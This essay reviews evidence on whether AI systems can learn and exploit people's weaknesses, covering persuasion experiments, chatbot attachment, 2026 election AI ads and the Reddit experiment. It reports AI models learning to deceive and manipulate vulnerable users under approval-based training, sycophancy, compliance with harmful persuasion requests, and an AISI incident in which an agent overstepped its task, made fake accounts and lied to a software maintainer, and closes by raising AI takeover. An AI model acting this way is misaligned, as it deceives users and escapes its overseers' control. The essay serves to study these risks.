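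## Whether AI learns people's weaknesses from its users

An AI could learn from its conversations how to exploit people, without anyone telling it to. The frightening possibility is a feedback loop in which a system with many users learns which approaches succeed, becomes more influential, attracts more users and then learns faster still. This loop requires that the AI can discover what people are like, that this knowledge helps it change their minds or behaviour, and that success with one person makes it better at influencing the next. The last condition has the least evidence from real users.

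### Working out what people hide

AISI has used a guessing game to study whether AI can read people. One player tries to infer a fact that the other may be hiding. The researchers have collected 5,060 conversations involving 35 models. In a talk about AISI's research, Gausen called AI "superhuman" at extracting secret information, based on deception games with 16,000 participants.

In those games, participants had an incentive to withhold the information if their partner was an AI. An AI could therefore do well by passing as human, which is a different skill from noticing what someone is leaving out. An AI could also be superhuman while being only slightly better than people and often wrong. For example, it would qualify if it guessed right 57 percent of the time and people managed 53 percent.

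But a small advantage in guessing could grow over repeated conversations. Suppose the secret is the answer to a yes-or-no question, both answers are equally likely, and the guesser makes a fresh guess after each of 51 conversations, then goes with the majority. Someone whose individual guesses are right 53 percent of the time would end up with the correct answer about 67 percent of the time, and at 57 percent accuracy per guess this would rise to about 84 percent. These figures assume that the mistakes are independent, so they are probably too high, because a person who hides something well in one conversation will probably hide it the same way in the next.

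An everyday AI assistant rarely has to infer people's weaknesses, because users tell it about themselves. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of them had used general chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than products designed for companionship. The same people then talked with an AI for a month. On average, they rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 on a 100-point scale, well above their ratings for feeling understood by the AI or relying on it. This comfort also grew over the month among those who discussed their feelings and personal lives, compared with those who discussed politics.

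Future devices could collect much more than people choose to type. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) imagines glasses with a built-in AI that takes in everything the wearer sees and hears. A virtual salesperson could read a customer's face, discover their reservations in conversation and adjust its pitch, as a good human salesperson already does. Rosenberg wants regulators to make such characters look different from real people and announce when they are promoting something, and for whom. His argument is about what the technology would allow, and so far it seems that the extra knowledge would help the salesperson surprisingly little.

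### Whether knowing someone helps to persuade them

In the *Science* study, personalising messages added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect, and AISI found this consistently. Simon notes that people have worried about personalised political messages since the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used data from millions of Facebook users to target voters. The results for AI give this worry little support. Hackenburg and colleagues attributed AI's lead over human experts to its ability to supply a lot of information quickly, which doesn't require knowing the listener.

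One well-known experiment points the other way. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than humans in 64 percent of the comparisons that were not ties. Without those facts, it was not clearly more persuasive than humans. The *Science* study had about 85 times as many participants and tested many more models and issues, so it deserves more weight on the average effect. Still, personal information may matter more in some kinds of argument than in others.

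Neither experiment gave the AI secrets about the people it tried to persuade. A person's age and party help to predict their opinions, but the original worry was about an AI that knows of someone's affair, gambling debt or estranged brother. Researchers can't ethically give an AI such information and instruct it to exploit people's secrets. The small average effect therefore applies to the kind of personalisation a polite campaigner might use, and we don't know how much more an AI could achieve through blackmail.

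An average can also hide a few people who are very easy to persuade. If knowing personal details added 30 points for 2 percent of people and nothing for everyone else, the average gain would be 0.6 points, which is compatible with the *Science* result. This would hardly matter to a political campaign, but it would matter a great deal to an AI looking for human proxies, because the AI could ignore the other 98 percent.

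An AI might also get much of the benefit of having intimate knowledge of its users by acting as if it had some, since people may respond more to feeling known than to how much information the AI has about them. Kirk and colleagues gave some of their participants an AI that could read their earlier conversations. Participants rated its memory of them at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the AI without this access, but memory mostly made no difference to how engaging they found the AI or how attached they became. People also rated a warm, friendly AI as considerably more personalised than a cold one, even when neither remembered anything about them.

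### Advisers with a hidden aim

In a smaller experiment, an AI steered people towards bad decisions quite effectively, and it hardly seemed to need psychological tricks. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary problems about either money or emotions. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that didn't exist or, in the emotional problems, blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking with an AI.

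Some participants got a neutral agent that tried to help them. Others got an agent with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option. A third group got a manipulative agent that also had a list of established psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency.

| Participants who switched to a harmful option | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
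| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Financial problems | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |

The paper's summary gives slightly different financial figures (35.8 percent for the neutral agent and 62.3 percent for the agent with only a hidden aim), but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

These percentages compare sabotage with good advice, so they overstate what manipulation did on its own. The neutral agent helped 28 percent of participants with emotional problems and 32 percent of those with financial ones switch to the best option. Sabour and colleagues had no group that decided without an AI. The choices were also imaginary, and most people would probably examine a product more carefully before spending their own money on it.

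The tactics made no significant difference to how many people switched, which fits Google DeepMind's later finding that more frequent manipulation had little additional effect in conversations about public policy. The tactics may even have made the hidden aim easier to notice. Among people who discussed financial problems, nobody who talked with the neutral agent mentioned suspecting an ulterior motive, compared with about 13 percent of those whose agent had only a hidden aim and 29 percent of those whose agent also had tactics. Most people still called the manipulative agents helpful.

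Sabour and colleagues found hints that some people were easier to exploit. In financial decisions, participants with lower self-esteem switched to harmful options more often. The same seemed true of unemployed participants and those who trusted AI more, but the evidence for those two groups was weak. The researchers rightly excluded people whose health might make them vulnerable to distress, so the experiment doesn't show how the most vulnerable users would have fared.

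If an AI with a secret goal and no list of tactics can do this to strangers, it may not need to learn much about human weakness. Its influence comes mostly from people's trust in it as an adviser. The danger therefore depends less on the AI learning from its users, because a system could mislead people on its first day, and more on whether people come to trust and depend on AI over time.

### How attachment grows

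Kirk and colleagues tested this in their month-long experiment, in which people talked with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers made five versions of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, confided in the user, and claimed to have feelings and experiences. The researchers call the warmer versions relationship-seeking.

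After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones. People also felt less understood by the AI over time.

Attachment moved in the opposite direction. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. This separation distress was about 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose over the month for everyone, but faster for those with a warm AI. People who had talked with a warm AI also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44 percent chose to.

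Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI, so part of it may be the ordinary sadness of something ending. The effects were also modest on average. Kirk and colleagues found that 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. But about 28 percent would have shown this pattern if changes in wanting and liking had been unrelated, so the share alone is little cause for alarm. Comparing groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked with a warm AI instead of a cold one, roughly one more showed the pattern. Among people who discussed emotional subjects with a warm AI, it was one more for every 11, compared with those who discussed politics with a cold one.

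None of this made people measurably happier or healthier after four weeks, although conversations with a warm AI briefly improved their mood. People who discussed emotional subjects ended up in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. They also relied on the AI more, by about 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. The researchers measured reliance partly by whether people acted on the AI's advice, so it is probably the result that matters most for manipulation. They did not test whether the attached participants were easier to persuade.

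The researchers kept each version's setting fixed during the month, so the AI did not get better at winning people over. Attachment grew because people kept coming back. A chatbot with a billion users could therefore become harder to give up without learning anything from them.

Attachment peaked at about half of the maximum warmth setting, and people found the warmest version off-putting. A company that kept adjusting its chatbot to maximise engagement would settle near the peak, even if it overshot at first. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was at about 0.3 on their dial, not far from the peak at 0.5.

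### Training on approval

Companies don't usually set out to make chatbots exploit people, but some ways of training them reward it. After a model has learned from a huge amount of text, developers refine it by having its replies scored and adjusting it to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the score is a user's thumbs up, training reinforces whatever users approve of. That is often a correct and useful answer, but it may also be flattery, a comforting falsehood, or encouragement to do something the user already wanted to do. The process doesn't distinguish between these, so a model can learn to manipulate users without any wish to do so.

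Paid raters have similar weaknesses, but a model normally has no information about the rater who will score it, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general. Users, however, reveal a lot about themselves before they rate a response, so the model can learn to please different people in different ways, including ways that would appal most users.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, on feedback from other AI models playing the users. In one setting, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that supported it. In another, users wanted to book a flight, but the booking tool failed and they disliked hearing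 about the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

The researchers then changed the simulated users so that only 2 percent would reward harmful encouragement. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to identify them and give harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else decent advice. It could still do this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups. This is very close to the original fear, because training on simulated users taught the model both whom to exploit and how.

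This behaviour was also hard to detect or prevent. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model that targeted 2 percent of users scored the same as before training. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little to prevent it, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another AI to discard harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about the booking and began to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When the researchers let one of the trained models reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

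Williams and colleagues built the rewards for bad behaviour into their simulation, so the experiment shows what training would do if some users rewarded harm, but doesn't measure how many real users would. They argue that the number hardly matters if 2 percent is enough for the AI to learn the behaviour. But a real company has many other sources of feedback that reward different behaviour, and real gullible people aren't described to the AI in a consistent way. When the researchers tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, the method became unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm than training on one or two. Slow manipulation may be harder to learn, at least with the methods of 2024.

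A milder version soon happened with real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it was far too sycophantic. It praised bad ideas, validated people's doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the standard tests looked good and the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it.

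The episode confirms that approval from real users can push a widely used model towards telling them what they want to hear. It is also an example of the adaptation sceptics describe, since users complained publicly and the company reversed course within days. But this failure was unusually easy to notice because the model flattered everybody. If it had flattered only the 2 percent who would never complain, the company might not have received any complaints.

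Later research suggests that the incentive did not disappear with the update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did. In experiments with 1,604 people, a sycophantic AI made participants more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Yet they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Kirk and colleagues add that developers tend to collect ratings after single conversations, when a warm AI is most appealing. A company could therefore train its models to behave in ways that its users would like less a month later.

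### What a billion conversations could teach

Sycophancy is a crude skill, and a company with a billion conversations could in principle discover much finer ones. The following example is only an illustration. Suppose that a company wants to compare versions of its chatbot by how far each one changes people's opinions on a 100-point scale. People differ a lot, so the results have a standard deviation of 25 points, meaning that a typical result lies about 25 points from the average. The company wants to notice a difference between two versions as small as 0.1 points. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the number of people that each version needs is about

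15.7 × (25 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 980,000.

No university could afford this experiment, but a company with a billion conversations could compare about 1,000 versions at once, each with a different million people.

The gain from doing so depends on how much the versions' true effects differ. If those effects had a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 1,000 versions would probably be about 1.6 points better than the average. The company could then make 1,000 variations on the winner and repeat the process. If each new set varied as much as the last, ten rounds would add 16 points, more than AI's entire effect in the experiments with experts. But later rounds would probably add less, because in most kinds of optimisation the easy improvements come first.

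Comparing whole versions is also an inefficient way to learn. The *Science* study's method for picking the most persuasive replies learned from only about 56,000 conversations, and a billion conversations would be nearly 18,000 times as many. But the method barely improved commercial models, and nobody knows whether more data would have helped.

### What interrupts the loop

This example differs from reality mainly because companies don't ask a billion people what they believe before and after each conversation. They can see whether people click thumbs up, keep typing, come back the next day or pay for a subscription. A system trained on these signals will get better at keeping people's attention and approval, but not necessarily at changing their votes. It may even get worse at that, since the easiest way to earn approval is to agree with what people already think.

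Advertising could narrow the gap, because advertisers find out whether people bought something. A company that rewarded its chatbot for sales would be training it on real decisions. The chatbot would learn to persuade people to buy things, and some of that skill might carry over to other decisions, as a human salesperson's does. An AI company's owner, or a government, could also measure political opinions directly. So companies and governments could quickly remove this obstacle if they chose to.

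A deployed model also usually doesn't learn from its conversations as they happen. Its developer fixes its internal settings before release, and every copy keeps them until the next version. A memory feature lets the chatbot look up notes on a particular user, but this teaches it nothing it could use on anyone else. Lessons from one person reach others only when the company selects data, trains a new model and releases it. This feedback loop takes weeks or months, and each time people have a chance to examine the data and test the result. Williams and colleagues give reasons to doubt that standard tests would catch a subtle problem, but people are still in a much better position than if the system improved by the hour. Letting models learn continuously from users would remove most of that protection.

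Learning from users may also bring diminishing returns. People get used to charm, as the participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment did, and a trick that works on the first million people may be too well known to work on the next hundred million. An AI that learned only from experience would then have to keep learning just to remain as effective. Dependence is an exception, because people can recognise that they use something too much and still not stop.

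A model can also learn a lot about human weakness without any users. Its training text includes psychology journals, romance novels, confessions on internet forums and accounts of well-known frauds. The best models are already more persuasive in text than expert persuaders, although nobody trained them on a billion user reactions. User data would probably help most with what people don't write down, such as when a lonely person stops checking what a chatbot tells them.

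### Manipulation that nobody asked for

An AI that knows people's weaknesses is dangerous only if it uses them, whether or not someone asks it to. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, tested whether models would do so on request. Their organisation, FAR.AI, asked leading models to persuade a simulated user on 600 topics, from the merits of cake to kidnapping for ransom. Another AI judged only whether each message was an attempt to persuade, not whether it worked.

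Many models complied even with terrible requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining the terrorist group ISIS, and GPT-4o-mini tried to convince someone to attack strangers with a wrench. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade people in about 30 percent of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. GPT-4o refused between 10 and 40 percent of the clearly harmful requests, but almost none after the researchers retrained it on harmful examples.

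These models are now old, and Google quickly reduced the problem after FAR.AI reported it. A later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less likely to argue for extreme positions. The test also measures obedience. A model that writes propaganda on request is useful to a dictator or a terrorist recruiter, but that isn't evidence that it would manipulate anyone on its own initiative.

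An incident at AISI is better evidence of that. In July 2026, AISI was testing whether AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had given them access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what had happened.

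Some of this action was directed at people. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that tried to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. Semafor reported that the model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and that it created fake accounts to urge the maintainer on, then lied to people by claiming the code was an innocent mistake. Semafor also noted that, under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive".

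The researchers had asked for a solution to a hacking problem, and hackers do deceive people, so the deception was not entirely unprompted. It also occurred in only a small minority of runs, under conditions that AISI had deliberately made permissive. But nobody had told the model to deceive a stranger, and it did so because a person was an obstacle to its goal. It needed neither training on users' approval nor special knowledge of the developer's fears or secrets. Fixing the incentives that produce sycophancy would therefore not prevent this kind of manipulation, since almost any goal can give an AI a reason to mislead people who are in the way.

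## Whether persuasion in experiments carries over to the world

If AI changed people's minds as easily outside experiments as it does inside them, somebody should have noticed by now. Campaigns and intelligence agencies want to influence people, and they can use much the same models that beat expert persuaders in the tests by Hackenburg and colleagues. In November 2026, Tadepalli looked for signs that AI persuasion was working in politics and on social media, and found none. This is good evidence about adverts and fake accounts, but much weaker evidence about chatbots that people choose to consult, some of which seem to have influenced their users a great deal.

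### The 2026 midterms

Tadepalli's main example is the American midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans, who did about 90 percent of the spending, lost badly. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, also concluded for NPR that the ads were ineffective, although Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning to use the technology. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often depicted in deepfakes (fabricated videos of real people), won his Senate race in Texas.

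Tadepalli takes the $187 million from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) describes the group's method. Its researchers followed news reports about AI ads, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and watched for AI visuals in the ads they were already monitoring. They call the result an undercount because they would miss an ad if nobody could tell that AI had helped to make it. By early September they had found 164 ads, with total spending of just under $80 million. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, adds that the final total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. This implies that the 2024 figure was at most about $62,000, so almost any substantial spending in 2026 would have looked like a huge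 increase.

The total measures what campaigns paid to show these ads. In many of them, AI made the pictures or video, and people could still have chosen the message. Viewers couldn't argue with an ad or ask it questions. In the *Science* study, according to Simon, talking with an AI was 41 to 52 percent more effective than reading a single AI-written message. The failure of AI-generated ads is therefore weak evidence about AI that can hold a conversation.

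The election result is weak evidence even about whether the AI ads worked, because Republicans lost despite spending more on advertising in general. Between 28 September and 11 October, $267 million of ad spending benefited Republican Senate candidates and $196 million benefited Democrats, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026). Anyone who concluded from the loss that AI ads don't persuade people would have to conclude the same about ordinary ads.

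Tadepalli has a better argument. If AI messages had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their final polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. National polls underestimated them too. According to Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Democrats led by about 9 points in polls from the last three weeks and were on track to win the House vote by about 14.

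But the polls may have been wrong for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Morris thinks most of the error arose because pollsters reached a politically representative group of people but misjudged which of them would vote. Political Wire's *A First Look at How the Polls Did* (2026) quotes Pew Research describing deep dissatisfaction with President Trump and much greater enthusiasm among Democratic supporters. Suppose, for illustration, that AI ads gained Republicans 1 point in the final two weeks, while mistakes about turnout hid 6 points of the Democratic lead. That lead would then have been 5 points larger than the polls showed, as it was. The final polls would also already reflect any effect of ads that voters saw in the summer. So the comparison makes a large, late swing from AI ads unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one.

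### Chatbots that text voters

Some campaigns also used AI to hold conversations with voters, which is closer to what the experiments tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who had chatbots text voters even though he was "personally pretty against AI." Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that only 1.7 percent of the voters one campaign targeted replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations.

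Other reported figures are higher, but not by enough to change the conclusion. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a texting firm put the reply rate at 5 to 10 percent and said that 10 to 20 percent of the people who replied exchanged ten or more texts. The firm sells this service, so it has a reason to quote its better results. NPR also reports that 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts.

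These numbers measure whether people answered, not whether the chatbot changed their minds. They also don't include a reply rate for campaign texts written by humans. People ignore most of those too, so a reply rate of 1.7 percent could be low, normal or even high. The few hundred people who stayed for an hour gave the chatbot more time than most participants gave the AI in the experiments, though an hour of texting probably includes long pauses.

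Even a real advantage for AI might be hard to see in an election. Simon cites a cost of $48 to $75 per voter persuaded by AI. At that rate, a campaign with $10 million could persuade between 133,000 and 208,000 people, compared with 100,000 by older methods. The extra voters would be valuable in a close race, but nobody could detect them in national polls that were wrong by 5 points. The estimate therefore fits Tadepalli's evidence quite well. AI may already be somewhat more cost-effective than older methods without being anything like a superweapon.

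### Influence operations

Governments that secretly try to influence foreigners have fewer scruples than a campaign, but they don't seem to have done much better. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on the subject, from 2024, which covered five operations that had used its models. Investigators rate such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (the material stayed within one community on one platform) to 6 (it led to a policy change or violence). None of the five scored above 2. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

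Later reports describe somewhat more reach. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that an operation of Chinese origin had used ChatGPT to write Spanish-language articles criticising the United States and had placed them in mainstream Latin American news outlets, sometimes as paid content. Those outlets could reach far more people than a few fake accounts, but getting an article published doesn't show that readers believed it. Ben Nimmo, the OpenAI investigator who devised the Breakout Scale, said in June 2025 that these operations generally hadn't gained more engagement by using AI.

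Tadepalli also cites the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, which found hundreds of fake accounts that opposed export controls and argued that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that a slick one-liner from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind about this. That seems right, but fake accounts can also work by making an opinion look common. A reader might come to think that "everyone" opposes export controls without remembering any particular post.

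OpenAI's reports are also a selected sample, because they can only cover operations that use its models and that it catches. An operation that ran a free model on its own computers, with accounts that nobody recognised as fake, would not appear in them. Still, it would be odd if all the successful operations were missing from the reports, unless success and secrecy go together much more closely than they usually do.

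The general impression that real-world effects are small is also why Linch ranked current AI between the median human and the median professional at most, with moderate uncertainty and some notable exceptions. If that impression comes mainly from ads, texts and bots, its main limitation is also that the audiences hadn't asked to hear from them.

### The Reddit experiment

AI did much better on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit debating forum where the Zurich researchers secretly used it. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their view. The researchers' AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments between November 2024 and March 2025.

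According to the researchers' draft, about 18 percent of the comments earned a delta when the AI tailored them to what it had inferred about the user from their earlier posts. The rate was 17 percent without this tailoring, 9 percent for a model trained to imitate the forum's successful comments, and about 3 percent for human users. As in most of the laboratory studies, personal information made little difference.

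None of the users had agreed to take part, and the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The AI posed as a rape victim and as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers had falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. They then disclosed the experiment to the moderators, who complained to the university. The university issued a warning, and the researchers agreed not to publish their results.

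The experiment answers some of Tadepalli's objections to laboratory studies. Tadepalli calls those studies "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and trust the AI by default. Nobody paid the Reddit users to read anything, and the AI had to compete with human commenters for their attention. But the users had publicly asked strangers to change their minds, which makes them about the easiest audience to persuade outside a laboratory. They also give up nothing when they award a delta, and may only mean that someone has raised a good point.

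### Experiments during real elections

Another objection is that people may not care much about the issues in an experiment. Many people care a great deal about elections, and a team led by Hause Lin tested AI persuasion during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. The participants knew that they were talking to an AI.

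In the American experiment, held before the 2024 presidential election, an AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was roughly four times the effect earlier researchers measured for video ads. An AI supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters only about 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, the AI moved people who opposed its candidate by about 10 points.

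Strong opinions seemed to protect people from persuasion, since the American effects were well below the 13.9 points that AI achieved on British policy questions. Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years, so AI probably had little new to tell them. But AI still had some effect, which counts against the idea that it can only change opinions people don't care about.

The study still recruited people who agreed to spend several minutes with a chatbot, and they may be more open to its arguments than people who would refuse. Voters outside a study can simply stop the conversation. The comparison with ads also favors the AI, because the conversations were much longer than a typical ad. A more useful comparison for a campaign would be the effect per dollar, including the cost of getting people to start talking.

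### Delusions and attachments

The most extreme cases of influence outside experiments involve people who were already using a chatbot for something else. In August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman described one in *The New York Times*. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, had asked ChatGPT a question about the number pi. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking with it, and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's computers. He asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He sent warnings to security experts and government agencies. His belief began to weaken when he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not real.

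Brooks acted on what the chatbot told him, as a human proxy would have to. No campaign text is publicly known to have had an effect like this on anyone. However, ChatGPT apparently had no plan for him. It encouraged whatever he was already excited about, which is much easier than steering someone towards a goal of its own. His case also supports the view that a rival AI can expose a falsehood, though he had to think of asking one.

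It is hard to estimate how common such cases are. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

The first number does not show how many people ChatGPT made ill. According to the World Health Organization, about 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia, which is more than four times the share that OpenAI found. Some of these people would use ChatGPT and talk about their delusions even if it never encouraged them. To estimate the chatbot's contribution, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or compare users of a more sycophantic version with users of a less sycophantic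 one.

In seven lawsuits filed in November 2025, plaintiffs directly blame ChatGPT for harming users. Four concern people who died by suicide, and three come from people, including Brooks, who say that ChatGPT drove them into delusions or a breakdown. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, and designed it to keep people emotionally engaged. These are allegations, and people sue over the worst cases. But the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew, makes the general mechanism plausible.

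Attachment to an AI has also affected a company's decisions. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost something like a friend, and within days the company made the old model available again to paying customers. There is no sign that GPT-4o tried to bring this about. Protesting took its users little effort, and the model wasn't especially capable by today's standards.

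### When people come to the AI

These results are fairly consistent when sorted by who started the conversation. The ads, texts and fake accounts reached people who were doing something else, and had little visible effect. The Reddit users had asked for arguments, and Brooks had opened ChatGPT himself. How much an AI's results in experiments matter in the world depends on the settings in which people use it and what it can do there, which researchers sometimes call its deployment scope. This scope matters because a campaign has to get people's attention first, while an assistant already has it.

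People already bring political questions to chatbots. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate of 650,000 such questions a week, from a study commissioned by a Democratic-aligned public relations firm. That is more than 20 times the number of conversations that NPR's 2.5 million campaign texts produced, and people asked these questions without being texted first. In a poll reported in Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026), 15 percent of voters planned to ask a chatbot about candidates, and 62 percent planned to use Google search, which now shows AI summaries above its results. The two groups may overlap.

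An assistant that slanted its answers could therefore matter without being very persuasive. Suppose 15 percent of voters ask a chatbot about the candidates and it changes the votes of 1 in 50 of them. That would be 0.3 percent of all votes. Each changed vote moves from one side to the other, so the margin would shift by 0.6 points. This could decide a close race, but it is about an eighth of the national polling error in 2026, so Tadepalli's comparison with the polls would not detect it.

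People may also resist a chatbot less than they resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking with a human. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. Few people care deeply about when to exercise, so this may not hold for politics, where they have more reason to argue.

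An assistant's influence may be modest too. In the Higher Ground Labs poll, about a third of voters trusted information from candidates more than information from AI, and another third trusted neither. People who ask a chatbot when the polls close may ignore its opinion of the candidates. Macdonald (2026) describes a study in which nearly 2,900 young voters with no party used a chatbot built to give voting advice, and the researchers found big effects on what they knew. A slanted chatbot could presumably teach people a slanted version of where the parties stand, but people can learn about the parties without changing their vote.

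The failure of ads and bots is a good reason to doubt that AI could soon persuade whole populations by contacting people out of the blue, but it does little to rule out persuasion by an AI adviser that someone already trusts. The Brooks case doesn't show that an assistant could steer a minister, however. Unlike a minister, Brooks had no staff to question what the chatbot said, and the chatbot wasn't pursuing any particular goal.

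### Evidence that would settle it

AI persuasion seems weak outside experiments, and better evidence could distinguish between two explanations. AI may persuade well but rarely get people to listen, or its effects may depend on the artificial conditions of an experiment and would be small even if people listened.

A campaign could test this cheaply by randomly assigning voters to receive texts from either an AI or a human canvasser, then surveying everyone, including those who never replied. If the AI did better among people who engaged, and the overall effect was small only because so few did, the limiting factor would be attention. Comparing only those who replied could mislead, because an AI might attract replies from different people than a human would.

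Researchers would need help from the companies that run AI assistants to test them. A company could ask volunteers for permission to vary their chatbot's advice at some point in the next year, without telling them when or on what subject. Whenever a volunteer raised the chosen subject, the chatbot would slightly favour one of two equally good products or charities, and the company would record what people bought or gave. To detect a difference of 1 percentage point in a choice that people would otherwise split evenly, it would need about 39,000 people in each group, which is a small number for a company with a billion users. If people who rely on the chatbot every day chose the favoured option much more often than occasional users did, trust would be part of the reason, although the company would have to allow for other differences between daily and occasional users.

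AI companies may already have some of the data needed to tell whether persuasion carries over to the world. They regularly release new versions of their models to some users before others, and these versions differ in how much they flatter users and what they recommend. If users who got a version early also began to make different decisions earlier, the version probably caused the change. OpenAI's withdrawn update was one chance to make this comparison, and advertising on ChatGPT creates many more, because advertisers can see what people buy.

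None of this would show how officials respond to an adviser they have trusted for years. Governments could study that in crisis exercises. Some teams would get an AI assistant that is accurate nearly all the time but has a hidden aim on one decision, and others would get a human adviser with the same record and aim. If officials noticed the human's hidden aim much more often than the AI's, the objection that politicians have always coped with biased advisers would be much weaker.

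## Whether influence over people could become permanent control

An AI could be more persuasive than any human and still never gain lasting control over humanity. To gain that control, it would have to influence decisions that carry real power and keep that power even if the people who run its machines changed their minds. It would also have to overcome its opponents, including rival AIs, and get past the safeguards of developers and governments.

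### Decisions that matter

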